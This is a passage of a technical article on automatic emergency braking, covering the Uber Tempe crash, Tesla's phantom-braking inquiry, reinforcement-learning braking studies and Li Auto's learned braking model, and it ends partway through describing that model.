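On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo XC90 in Tempe struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The ride-hailing company Uber had fitted the car with its experimental driving system. The car had been travelling at about 71 km/h and was still doing 63 km/h at impact. An Uber operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but was looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show.

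NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) names the operator's distraction as the probable cause and lists Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond. The investigators also reconstructed what the software was doing in those seconds.

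The system combined radar, cameras and lidar, and sorted each object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the system predicted that it would stay where it was. Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded its past positions.

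| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8–2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
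| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency, holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. For four seconds, until 1.2 seconds before impact, it predicted that she would either stand still or move along the next lane with the traffic. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass her on the right, although she was walking from left to right.

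The NTSB says that developing such systems relies on machine learning, and the classifier was almost certainly the learned part. Engineers had presumably written the rules for using its output, including the one that discarded the woman's past positions whenever her classification changed. Switching between "bicycle" and "vehicle" for a person wheeling a bicycle at night is an understandable mistake, but it became dangerous because the path prediction depended on the label.

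A simpler tracker that ignored the woman's class and extended her movement in a straight line could have predicted the crossing from the same measurements. By 4.2 seconds before impact, the lidar had followed her for a full second, and the car was still about 80 metres away. The straight-line prediction would have put her in the car's path, and braking at 2.5 m/s² would have stopped the car in time, ignoring brake delay. But a system that extends every sideways movement also brakes for people who walk to the kerb and stop, and the straight-line predictions in the system built by Betschinske and Peters produced mostly false activations at junctions. Predicting where an object is heading from its class is a reasonable way to avoid such errors, provided the classification is stable.

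Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they regularly met people crossing outside crosswalks, so the crossing was hardly an edge case. Yet the software did not assign such pedestrians the goal of crossing the road. It could predict a crossing only from their movement, and only if it classified them as pedestrians for long enough.

### One second without braking

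When the system finally recognised an emergency, it suppressed its planned braking for one second, as Uber had intended. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system used that second to check the hazard and look for another path, and the suppression ended early if the operator took over. The system did not alert the operator when the second began. Uber's design defined an emergency as any situation in which avoiding a collision required more than 7 m/s² of braking, or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Uber called the delay "action suppression" and said it was worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

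After the second had passed, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed if that would still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It never braked hard only to reduce the severity of an impact.

These rules conflicted. By definition, an emergency required more braking than the system would apply. During the one-second delay the car got closer, so a real obstacle that stayed in its path then required even more braking. The system could therefore brake after the delay only if the hazard had moved or the first measurement had been wrong. When the car was heading straight at a person, the design in effect left the emergency to the operator.

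Uber was accepting more missed activations in exchange for fewer false ones, and it had some reason to fear needless braking. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. False braking may not have contributed to those crashes, but hard, needless stops would have caused more rear-end crashes.

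NTSB's data can be used to estimate how the trade-off affected the impact speed. When the system detected the emergency, the car was travelling at 70 km/h, roughly 22 metres from the point of impact. The table compares the speeds at which it would have reached that point under different braking limits, ignoring brake delay except where stated.

| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
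|---|---|
| What happened | 63 km/h |
| Immediate braking within Uber's limits | 50–56 km/h |
| Immediate braking, with the build-up limit Uber adopted later | about 35 km/h |
| Full braking (9 m/s²) after a brake delay of 0.3 s | about 32 km/h |
| Full braking with no delay | Stops just short |

Removing only the one-second wait would have changed fairly little, because Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, and the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². That limit did more harm than the wait, and the late recognition did more than either. Still, even partial braking might have saved the woman's life, since a slower car hits less hard and arrives later, when she might have been out of its path.

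The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre can be reasonable in an experimental system that will produce false alarms. It objected to combining this delay with not braking when a crash was unavoidable, because together they left only the operator to prevent or soften the collision. People are poor at this kind of supervision. Research cited by the NTSB found that they are worse at noticing failures when an automated system rarely fails, so improving the system can make its operator a less reliable backup.

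Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with different software. The new version kept an object's past positions when its class changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It had no action suppression, braked even when it could only soften an impact, and let braking build up four times as fast. Uber reported no increase in false alarms. However, Uber was by then testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph (40 km/h), so the result is weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur at the 45 mph (72 km/h) it had allowed in Tempe.

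### Why the Volvo's own AEB was off

The XC90 came from the factory with forward collision warning and AEB that could respond to pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked when a person drove the car and switched off automatically when Uber's system took over. Volvo and Uber said this was because their radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to prioritize between braking commands if both systems sent them.

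Uber fixed both problems before testing resumed nine months later. It moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on when each system would have priority. The factory AEB then stayed on while Uber's software drove.

Volvo simulated how its system would have handled the crash, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The simulated system sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started to brake 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of the 20 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h).

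These results assume that the sensors worked perfectly. The simulated system recognised the woman as a threat as soon as she was within radar range and in the camera's view, at 50 metres. In the actual crash, Uber's radar and lidar detected her in time, but its software did not work out what she was or where she was going. Volvo's simulation therefore shows only that the braking rule would have been fast enough if perception had worked. In the recording from Uber's forward camera, she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, half a second after the simulated warning. Volvo's camera might have seen her earlier, and investigators at the site found the road much better lit than it appears in the video from the car's separate monitoring camera.

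The crash was also at the limit of what Volvo's system was designed for. Its pedestrian function worked at up to 43 mph (69 km/h), about the speed of the Uber car when the simulated braking began. According to the NTSB, the system could cut speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. A car braking from 43 mph would therefore still hit at 13 mph or more, so the three simulated impacts below 10 mph look slightly optimistic.

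Track tests are better evidence because they use real sensors. Thatcham Research, a British motor-industry test centre, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the Uber car's speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. In earlier Euro NCAP tests at speeds up to 60 km/h, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided an adult dummy crossing its path. Together with the simulation, these tests make it likely that the factory system would have prevented the death or made the impact much less severe.

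The tests do not show that a production AEB is better at perception in general. Volvo's system had a narrower job than Uber's. It had to find objects about to enter the car's path and brake for them at the last moment, so it had less need to predict what each road user would do several seconds later. Its decision stage was probably rule-based, but it also had to recognise a pedestrian, probably with a trained model. The tests also do not show how often Volvo's system would have braked needlessly if it had been left on while another computer drove the car.

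Uber also reran the crash with its software from September 2018. That version recognised the pedestrian from 88 metres away and started to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber's engineers knew about the crash when they changed the software, so the result confirms that they had fixed this failure but is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

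### Slowing for nothing on the motorway

Tesla's cars braked too readily. On 16 February 2022, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) describes rapid deceleration at motorway speeds, at random, without warning and often several times in one drive.

When the inquiry closed without a recall on 29 June 2026, it covered 695,000 cars. NHTSA's closing notice, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 incidents reported by Tesla, or 25,900 in total after removing duplicates. It lists no crashes or injuries. It gives a count of 3,547 different cars, or about seven incidents per car if that count covers all the reports. The rate of 1.7 complaints to NHTSA per thousand cars was about four times that of the CR-V and Accord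 in Honda's case, though the faults were in different functions.

In the typical complaint, the car slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

Following distances help explain the absence of crashes. If the driver behind slows by the same amount after a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by the reaction time multiplied by the speed lost, which is 13 metres for a loss of 32 km/h. Two cars one second apart at 113 km/h (70 mph) start with a gap of 31 metres, so 18 metres remain. At half a second apart, only about two metres remain. The braking was therefore dangerous mainly to people following very closely.

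A record of 25,900 incidents without a crash is good evidence that the risk per incident is low, but it does not prove that the risk is zero. If one incident in 8,600 led to a crash, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no crashes in 25,900. The record also depends on Tesla and its customers reporting such crashes.

NHTSA placed the fault in adaptive cruise control and in the two Tesla functions that also steer, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and called the problem "separate and distinct from" AEB. The unexpected braking happened only when one of those functions was on, whereas AEB monitors the road all the time and sounds and displays a warning when it intervenes. In its earlier *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), NHTSA still included false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking in its definition of the alleged defect, and asked Tesla whether AEB had activated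 in each incident.

The 25,900 incidents are therefore not a count of false AEB activations, and they do not directly measure how well Tesla's AEB is tuned. They are still relevant because cruise control and AEB can act on the same perception errors. Cruise control reacts to weaker evidence and from farther away. At 113 km/h, a car that starts to slow at a time to collision (TTC) of 3.6 seconds is 113 metres from the supposed object, while AEB with a threshold of 1.5 seconds would wait until 47 metres. Many false detections probably disappear in between, as the camera gets a closer view, so AEB's later trigger protects it from errors that disturb cruise control.

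### Cameras without radar

In mid-2021, Tesla changed these cars from combined radar and camera perception to cameras alone. In its closing notice, NHTSA said only that Tesla's complaint and field data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with" the change. Complaints to NHTSA began to rise that November, reaching 99 by the end of the year. The timing is consistent with the change contributing to the rise, but complaints also rose around a Tesla recall, the opening of the inquiry and press coverage.

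A better test would compare otherwise similar cars built just before and just after the change. NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's build date, hardware version and mileage, which is most of the data that comparison would need, but the notice does not include one.

Many of the complaints mention fast roads in sunshine with shadows across the surface. A camera could plausibly confuse a shadow with an object, since both can appear as a dark shape with a sharp edge. Radar would not, because a shadow does not reflect radio waves. But people often drive on motorways in sunshine, when most roads with trees, bridges or signs beside them have shadows. Without knowing how often the cars drove through shadows and did not brake, it is impossible to say how much more likely shadows made phantom braking.

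Combining two sensors reduces false detections only if the system requires them to agree. If camera and radar each report a false object in one scene in a thousand, independently, requiring both would cut the rate to one in a million. But if each also misses one real object in a hundred, requiring both means missing almost two in a hundred. Letting either sensor trigger the brakes reduces misses but increases false detections. Removing radar therefore does not necessarily cause more false braking, because radar also produces false detections, for example from bridges and steel plates, but the car does lose a check from a sensor that fails in different circumstances.

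These cars used learned perception, because finding vehicles in camera images depends on trained models, but their logic for following and braking was probably largely hand-written. If so, Tesla's phantom braking came from errors in the learned detector, and the braking rule worked as its engineers intended. A rule that required stronger evidence would keep some of these errors from triggering the brakes, while retraining the detector on shadows could remove the errors themselves.

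### Corrections and new errors by software update

Tesla released updates to address unexpected deceleration in February and March 2022, within weeks of the start of the inquiry. Incident reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that the agency closed the case because of this drop and the low hazard.

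The updates probably caused much of the drop in complaints, but the published figures are not enough to prove it. The notice gives no yearly totals for 2022 and 2023, so it doesn't show whether complaints dropped soon after the updates or declined gradually. Publicity faded over the same period, and some owners may have stopped using cruise control or stopped bothering to complain. Fading interest alone is unlikely to explain a fall this large. NHTSA received 354 complaints in the nine months before it opened the case, a rate of more than 470 a year, compared with about six a year in 2026.

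NHTSA also stated that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists, and that it could act again.

A software update can correct or introduce a fault in hundreds of thousands of cars within weeks, without a visit to a dealer. Tesla's change to cameras alone altered the input to the braking logic, and NHTSA's cautious wording leaves open the possibility that this caused many of the complaints that later updates had to address. Lowering a hand-written TTC threshold has a predictable effect, but retraining a detector may unintentionally change its response to some scenes, and every car with the same version will make the same mistake under the same bridge.

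New false activations are at least easy to notice. If 695,000 cars each drive 50 km a day, together they cover about 35 million km a day. An update that caused one needless slowdown every 10,000 km would produce about 3,500 on the first day, and a manufacturer that collects data from its cars could find out within hours.

An update that made the cars miss more emergencies would be much harder to notice. With one real emergency every 500,000 km, the same fleet would have about 70 a day. If an update raised the share of missed ones from 10% to 15%, three or four more cars would crash each day, and each crash would look like an ordinary collision involving an inattentive driver. Owners complain when their cars brake for nothing, but rarely know when AEB should have braked and didn't. Fast updates therefore tend to push a system towards braking less, which is the direction Uber chose deliberately.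 NHTSA's figures cover only unwanted slowdowns, so they cannot show whether Tesla's corrections also made its cars slower to react to real hazards.

Two fatal crashes that came to light after the closure illustrate how little outsiders can check. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*, matched a crash in Florida on 6 October 2025 to a report that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. A lorry had struck a Model 3 standing in a live motorway lane. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, did the same for a crash in Arizona on 31 October, in which a pickup ran into the back of another stationary Model 3. Both Tesla drivers died. In each report, Tesla recorded a speed of zero and an engaged driver-assistance function.

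Neither crash closely resembles the complaints in NHTSA's file. Both happened at night, both cars had stopped completely, and both were 2020 models, which the inquiry did not cover. Either car may have stopped because of a false detection, or because its driver had fallen asleep or become ill, since driver-assistance systems may stop the car when the driver no longer responds. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla blacked out the crash description and the software version in both reports as confidential business information. Without the version, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether the two cars were running the same software, or whether an update has since changed whatever made them stop.

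## Braking learned by trial and error in simulation

Tesla's updates could change what its cars detected, but hand-written logic probably still decided when they slowed. Some researchers have tried to train a program to make the braking decision itself through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The program crashes many times while it learns, so it trains in a simulator. Wang and colleagues, who trained Li Auto's controller on recordings from customers' cars, note that most earlier learned AEB systems had been tested only in simulators or on controlled datasets.

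At each step, the learning program, called an agent, receives a state, a short list of numbers such as the car's speed and the distance to a pedestrian. It then picks an action, such as braking hard or not at all. The simulator advances the scene by a fraction of a second and returns a reward, a number that scores the result. The agent's policy is its way of choosing an action for each state. Over thousands of short runs, called episodes, the agent adjusts its policy to collect as much total reward as possible.

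The designer never tells the agent when to brake, only what each outcome is worth. A minimal reward for braking has two penalties:

reward = −100 for a collision, −w for braking needlessly, 0 otherwise

With only the first penalty, the agent could brake for everything and lose nothing. With only the second, it would never brake.

### A simulated pedestrian

In *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017) trained an early agent of this kind to brake for a pedestrian beside a straight road. Its input is the car's speed and the pedestrian's relative position over the last five readings. Ten times a second it chooses between no braking and braking at 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 m/s². A neural network estimates how much reward each choice will bring by the end of the episode, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate.

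The reward at each step, with distance in metres and speed in metres per second, is:

reward = −(0.001 × distance² + 0.1) × speed lost in that step

If the car comes within three metres of a crossing pedestrian, which counts as a collision, the agent also loses 100 + 0.01 × speed².

The first term penalises all braking, but much more when the pedestrian is far away. Stopping from 50 km/h at full force loses the agent about 4 points if the car starts 20 metres from the pedestrian and about 28 points if it starts 50 metres away. A collision loses just over 100, so the agent scores higher if it stops whenever it would otherwise probably hit someone, and if it brakes late. Chae and colleagues included speed in the collision penalty so that the agent would still slow down when it could not avoid an impact. With their weights, however, the penalty is 102.8 points for hitting a pedestrian at 60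 km/h and 100.7 at 30 km/h, so the agent gains almost nothing from the slower impact, although the pedestrian would have a far better chance of surviving it.

Collisions became rare as the agent improved, so it had few to learn from, and its performance kept fluctuating. Chae and colleagues added a "trauma memory", a separate store of the last 1,000 steps associated with collisions. Each round of learning used 32 ordinary steps and 10 from this store. With the trauma memory, the agent settled on a good policy after about 2,000 episodes.

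They then ran 10,000 trials at each of 16 settings of the time to collision (TTC) at which the pedestrian stepped out. The car hit the pedestrian in 61.29% of trials at 0.9 seconds, 18.85% at 1.1 seconds and 0.74% at 1.3 seconds. There were no collisions at 1.5 seconds or above. When the pedestrian stayed on the pavement, the car never stopped unnecessarily.

Chae and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to cases that even full braking could not have prevented, which is broadly consistent with the braking formula. To stop three metres short at 9.8 m/s², a car needs a TTC of 1.03 seconds at 60 km/h and 1.22 seconds at 10 km/h, plus any brake delay. The formula also makes the result less impressive, because any controller that braked fully as soon as the pedestrian moved would have avoided every collision at a TTC of 1.5 seconds or more. It would also have made no needless stops, apart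 from those caused by measurement noise, because every simulated pedestrian either crossed or stood still, and none walked to the kerb and waited. The study did not compare the learned controller with a rule-based one, so it cannot show whether learning helped.

The agent also passed 18 simulated runs based on Euro NCAP's pedestrian test. In half of them the pedestrian walked at 5 km/h, slower than any in training, which is modest evidence that the policy could handle conditions it wasn't trained on.

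### What the weights do

The size of the penalty for needless braking acts much like a threshold. Suppose a car encounters 1,000 pedestrians walking towards the kerb, each time at the last point where it can still stop. Of these, 800 look almost certain to wait, and 0.5% of them step out. Another 160 are harder to read, and 5% step out. The last 40 seem about to cross, and 40% do.

If a pedestrian has probability p of stepping out, the agent's average penalty is 100 × p if it drives on and w × (1 − p) if it brakes. It should therefore brake when p is above w ÷ (100 + w).

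| Penalty for needless braking (w) | Agent brakes if p is above | Needless stops | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 972 | 0 |
| 1 | 1% | 176 | 4 |
| 10 | 9% | 24 | 12 |
| 100 | 50% | 0 | 28 |

Changing the reward weight w reduces collisions but adds needless stops, or the reverse, as moving a TTC threshold does. A threshold is easier to adjust because a new reward weight requires retraining, and two training runs with the same reward weights can produce different policies.

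An experiment with a camera-based agent shows how sensitive a policy can be to this balance. In *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning*, Asodia, Sharifi and Fallah (2026) trained the agent in the CARLA driving simulator to drive along a road where a parked vehicle hides part of a crossing. Six hand-written rules adjusted the reward during training. Three raised the weight on safety, for example when a pedestrian was on the crossing, and three raised the weight on speed, for example when it was clear. The researchers tested each version of the agent in 100 episodes under each of six combinations of traffic and visibility.

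With all six rules, the agent reached its goal safely in 95% to 99% of episodes. Without two of the safety rules, it succeeded in only 2% to 11% and hit something in nearly all the others. Without two of the speed rules, it became so cautious that in one condition 27% of episodes ran out of time. Removing all four brought the success rate back to between 79% and 94%, probably because safety and speed were roughly in balance again. The finished agent doesn't use these hand-written rules when it drives, but training with them largely determines how it behaves.

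An agent can learn to brake too often if emergencies are more common in training than on real roads. In half of Chae and colleagues' training episodes, the pedestrian crossed. If an agent trained on such a mix sees a movement that is nine times as common before crossing as before waiting, it will learn that the pedestrian has a 90% chance of crossing. If only one pedestrian in 1,000 on real roads steps in front of the car, the chance after that movement is 0.9%, and 111 of every 112 stops for it would be needless. Replaying collisions from a trauma memory can have a similar effect, because the agent sees them more often than they happen. Designers can correct for this by raising the penalty for needless braking, but only if they know how rare real emergencies are.

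### Learned brakes against rules

Chen, Gong and Yang (2025), in *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases*, tested a learned brake and a TTC rule in the same situations. Three cars follow one another, and the controller drives the middle one. The rule brakes at 7.5 m/s² when the TTC to the car in front falls below 1.4 seconds. The learned brake can choose any acceleration or braking force, and it loses 3,000 points for a crash and smaller amounts for getting close to either of the other cars. The researchers varied how hard the front and rear cars braked, in 400 combinations with 100 runs each. The learned brake avoided a collision in 99% of cases and the rule in 36.77%.

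Most of this gap probably comes from the information each controller had. The agent received the position, speed and acceleration of the car behind, while the rule ignored that car and always braked at full force. If the rear car braked more gently than the middle one, the rule could stop the middle car in time and still count as a failure because the rear car hit it. Hand-written rules can also account for the car behind. Gounis and Bassiliades (2021), in *Intelligent Momentary Assisted Control for Autonomous Emergency Braking*, mention a TTC-based design by Shin and colleagues that does so. The rule's 1.4-second threshold was also not tuned for the test. It comes from American road-design guidance on emergency deceleration, and at 7.5 m/s² it matches the braking limit only at about 76 km/h. A fairer test would give both controllers the same information and tune the rule on the training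 situations.

The policy learned a manoeuvre that no simple TTC rule would produce. When a lorry cut in behind the car while the vehicle ahead was braking, the policy briefly accelerated to open a gap and then braked harder, which prevented a collision in the simulation. On a real road, a driver whose car sped up towards braking traffic would probably be frightened and might brake, undoing the manoeuvre. The manoeuvre would also be disastrous if the lorry were a false detection.

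*How to Brake?* (Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg, 2025) also simulates three vehicles, and it combines learning with a formula. The vehicles weigh 4.5 to 5.9 tonnes and warn each other by radio. The first brakes as hard as it can, the last does the same after a delay, and the controller decides how the middle one should brake. The formula finds the constant deceleration that minimises total harm, which is calculated from the vehicles' masses and the square of the speed difference at impact. The learned policy can change its braking from moment to moment. When the warning arrives, the hybrid controller predicts the harm from both options and uses the one with the lower predicted harm.

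The researchers deliberately included a policy whose training they had stopped early, to see whether the formula could make up for its mistakes. Over 5,000 runs the results were:

| Controller | Runs with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 85.26% | 9.85 |
| Half-trained policy alone | 74.74% | 12.23 |
| Hybrid | 59.9% | 7.36 |

The half-trained policy crashed less often than the formula but did more harm on average, so its crashes must have been more severe. The hybrid did better than either because the policy and the formula each handled cases that the other could not. In 10,000 runs with fully trained policies and more varied speeds, the hybrid collided 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the formula and 93.91% for a middle vehicle that simply braked as hard as it could.

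These collision rates are high because the vehicles were only 5 to 10 metres apart at around 72 km/h, a gap of half a second or less. The formula was a reasonable baseline, but it could not brake gently and then hard. A two-stage formula might have narrowed the difference in performance. The hybrid never chooses the option it predicts will do more harm, but that prediction relies on correct figures for the other vehicles' braking power, distance and radio delay.

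*Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, a 2019 study, compared an agent that could steer and brake with a controller that braked in a straight line. The better of two learned policies reduced collisions and severe injuries at almost every speed and at times to collision (TTCs) from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Here too the learned controller had an ability that the other lacked, though engineers could also write a rule that swerves when it is too late to brake.

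A hand-written rule also avoided every collision in simulation. Gounis and Bassiliades designed it to brake when the distance to the car ahead falls below the stopping distance plus a margin. They assumed a flat, dry road, exact tracking of the car ahead and no brake delay.

### A braking agent for drowsy drivers

Hafidi, De Giovanni and colleagues (2026), in *Drowsiness-Aware Adaptive Autonomous Braking System based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report a 99.99% success rate for an agent that follows a single car in CARLA. It acts on its own speed, its last action, the radar distance and relative speed, and whether the driver is drowsy. It can brake at four strengths, coast or accelerate fully, so it works more like cruise control than AEB.

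A separate neural network detects drowsiness from two minutes of the driver's heart signal. In its final test it recognised 69 of 79 drowsy periods and wrongly flagged 2 of 79 alert ones. The data came from only ten volunteers. When the network detects drowsiness, the simulation delays the agent's action by half a second to represent the driver's slower reactions. This is a strange design for an automatic brake, which does not have to wait for the driver, so the experiment in effect tests whether the agent can cope with slow brakes. The agent coped, keeping almost the same average distance with the delay as without it (22.89 and 22.90 metres) by braking slightly harder.

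The researchers tested the agent in 1,000 episodes of 30 seconds and one ended early, so the success rate was 99.9%. The 99.99% figure may refer to time instead, because the car was closer than the safe distance for only 0.9 of the 30,000 seconds. With one failure in 1,000 episodes, the true failure rate could be about one in 200.

An episode succeeded if it lasted the full 30 seconds without a collision. A car that never moved would score 100% by that measure, and needless braking did not lower the score, although the reward did encourage the agent to keep up with the car ahead. The researchers compared the agent only with three other versions of the same learning method. They did not test a TTC rule or ordinary cruise control, which might have followed one car on a clear road equally well.

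### Testing on the training scenes

The test episodes used the same kind of scene as the training, with random changes to spacing and throttle. This is common in the field, but it is an easier test than a new situation. *Implicit Action Chunking for Smooth Continuous Control* (2026) includes an extreme case, a braking task with one scripted scene in CARLA. The car always starts from the same point at 60 km/h, and a pedestrian crosses the same stretch of road at 1 m/s, past the same two parked cars. An agent could pass by learning to brake a fixed number of seconds after the start, without reacting to the pedestrian. The scene is useful for comparing how smoothly methods brake, which is the paper's subject, but of little use for judging how they handle emergencies.

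Chen and colleagues did better on this point. They trained with the front car braking at about 7.5 m/s² and tested with braking from zero to 7.5 m/s², but used the same three-car line-up and simulator for both.

Another way to find weaknesses is to train the other traffic to cause them. *Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking Scenario* (2025) starts from a policy that had cut collisions behind a braking car to 5%, then trains other vehicles to make it crash as often as possible while obeying the traffic rules. This can uncover failures that random variation would take very long to produce. It cannot produce anything the simulator doesn't model, such as a low sun or a false radar echo, and the resulting collision rate is not an estimate of the rate in normal traffic.

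### Needless braking per kilometre

Few of these studies measure needless braking in a way that would help a carmaker. Chae and colleagues tested for it with pedestrians who stood still. Asodia and colleagues recorded false braking but combined it with other measures on a normalised scale. Chen and colleagues reported only collisions. In the study of the three radio-linked vehicles, every run began with an emergency, so needless braking could not occur.

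*Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares a learned safeguard with a reachable-set rule in simulation. The learned safeguard can override the car's main driving program by braking or changing lanes. The rule works out where other road users could physically go and intervenes if they could get in the car's way. Per 1,000 km, the learned safeguard braked hard 3.9 times and the rule 95.5 times. The learned safeguard also intervened about half as often (51.0 times against 96.3) and had fewer collisions (6.0 against 8.2).

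The learned version therefore did better on both kinds of error, but a rule that prepares for everything another driver could do is bound to brake too often. A production car that braked hard every 10 km would be unsellable, and carmakers avoid this with TTC rules based on the assumption that most drivers will carry on as they are. Much of the reduction in hard braking also came from changing lanes instead, which ordinary AEB cannot do.

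The distances don't correspond to ordinary driving either, because the researchers concentrated dangerous encounters to save computing time. They estimated that the collision rates in natural traffic would be 2.4 and 4.1 per million km, at least 2,000 times lower than in the simulation. They did not make the same conversion for the hard-braking rates, so it is unknown whether the safeguard would brake needlessly once in 1,000 km or once in 500,000 km of normal driving.

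### From simulated to real sensors

Policies trained in simulation usually perform worse on a real vehicle. Asodia, Dagda and colleagues (2025) list three causes in *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking*: real roads vary more than simulated ones, simulated sensors don't exactly match real ones, and vehicles respond differently to the same command.

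Chae and colleagues' agent illustrates the sensor problem. The simulator gave it the pedestrian's position directly, with slight noise. A real tracker's estimate of a standing pedestrian's position might shift by 30 centimetres between two readings a tenth of a second apart, which implies a speed of 3 m/s. Every training pedestrian who moved at 2 to 4 m/s was crossing the road, so the agent might brake for a person who had not moved. Real detectors also lose objects briefly, reclassify them, as Uber's software did in Tempe, and report objects that are not there. An agent that has never met these errors in training has had no chance to learn to ignore them.

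The car's brake delay also matters. Chae and colleagues' agent usually stopped about five metres from the pedestrian. A car at 60 km/h travels that far in 0.3 seconds, so an additional brake delay of that length would remove the margin. A TTC rule has the same problem, but an engineer can measure the delay and add it to the formula. No single number in a neural network represents the delay, so the engineer has to retrain the network or convert its commands to suit the car.

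Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, trained a driving policy in CARLA, where it received a perfect overhead map, and then moved it to a full-size Ford E-Transit van with one forward camera. Software labels the objects in the camera image and projects them onto an overhead map like the one in the simulator. Another program translates the policy's outputs into commands that suit the van's steering and brakes. The researchers also retrained the policy in the simulator, first with the new commands and then with imperfect maps. After about 30 minutes of calibration, and with no training on real roads, the van followed another car, avoided obstacles and responded to stop signs. This shows that a policy trained in simulation can drive a real vehicle, but the demonstration was small and tested general driving. The paper reports no rate of missed or needless emergency braking.

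Many developers instead vary the simulator's friction, lighting and sensor noise at random during training, so that the real world looks like one more variation. This works only for differences between simulation and reality that the designers thought to vary. Chen and colleagues trained a network to correct a camera-based detector's errors in locating the car behind, but both the images and the true positions came from CARLA. The network therefore learned to correct the errors the detector makes on simulated images, and these may differ from its errors on real ones.

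Learning from recorded driving avoids simulated sensors, but recordings don't include rewards. Asodia, Dagda and colleagues wrote software that scores each moment of a recording by the pedestrians, crossings and hidden areas in the camera image. On recordings from an Audi test car, its scores differed moderately from a human annotator's, and it flagged some unsafe moments that the annotator had missed. However, the researchers still trained their braking agents on simulated data.

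## Li Auto's learned braking model

Li Auto trained its braking network on recordings from customers' cars, so the network did not need adapting from simulated sensors to real ones. In June 2026 Wang and colleagues, all Li Auto employees, compared it with the company's hand-written rule, first in simulation and then over more than a billion kilometres on public roads. Theirs is probably the most direct comparison so far between a learned braking decision and a rule that a carmaker had already put into production.

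Li Auto had tuned its rule for several years. DeLuo (2022), in *How can Ideal AEB achieve a comeback?*, reports that the company dropped the supplier Mobileye and delivered its own AEB in December 2021. According to a companion paper from the company, *Learning to Annotate Delayed and False AEB Events* (Hao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the rule picks one "focal target" from the tracked objects, calculates the time to collision (TTC) with that target, checks some other conditions and then decides whether to brake.

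### Three seconds of movement

The network assesses everything the car is tracking instead of choosing a single target. It still relies on the tracks from the perception stage, and it uses 60 readings for each road user, covering three seconds of movement.

The network is a small transformer, a design best known from language models. Its central operation, attention, weighs how much each item in a set matters to the others. The calculation has four steps:

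1. The network turns the state of each road user at each reading into a list of 64 numbers.
2. Attention over time condenses each road user's 60 readings into one summary. A cyclist who has been slowing for a second therefore looks different from one who has just reached the same speed from a standstill.
3. Attention across road users relates these summaries to one another and to the car's own movement. If the car ahead is slowing behind a stopped lorry, the network can take the lorry into account.
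4. The network merges everything into one summary of the scene and calculates the probability that the car should brake.

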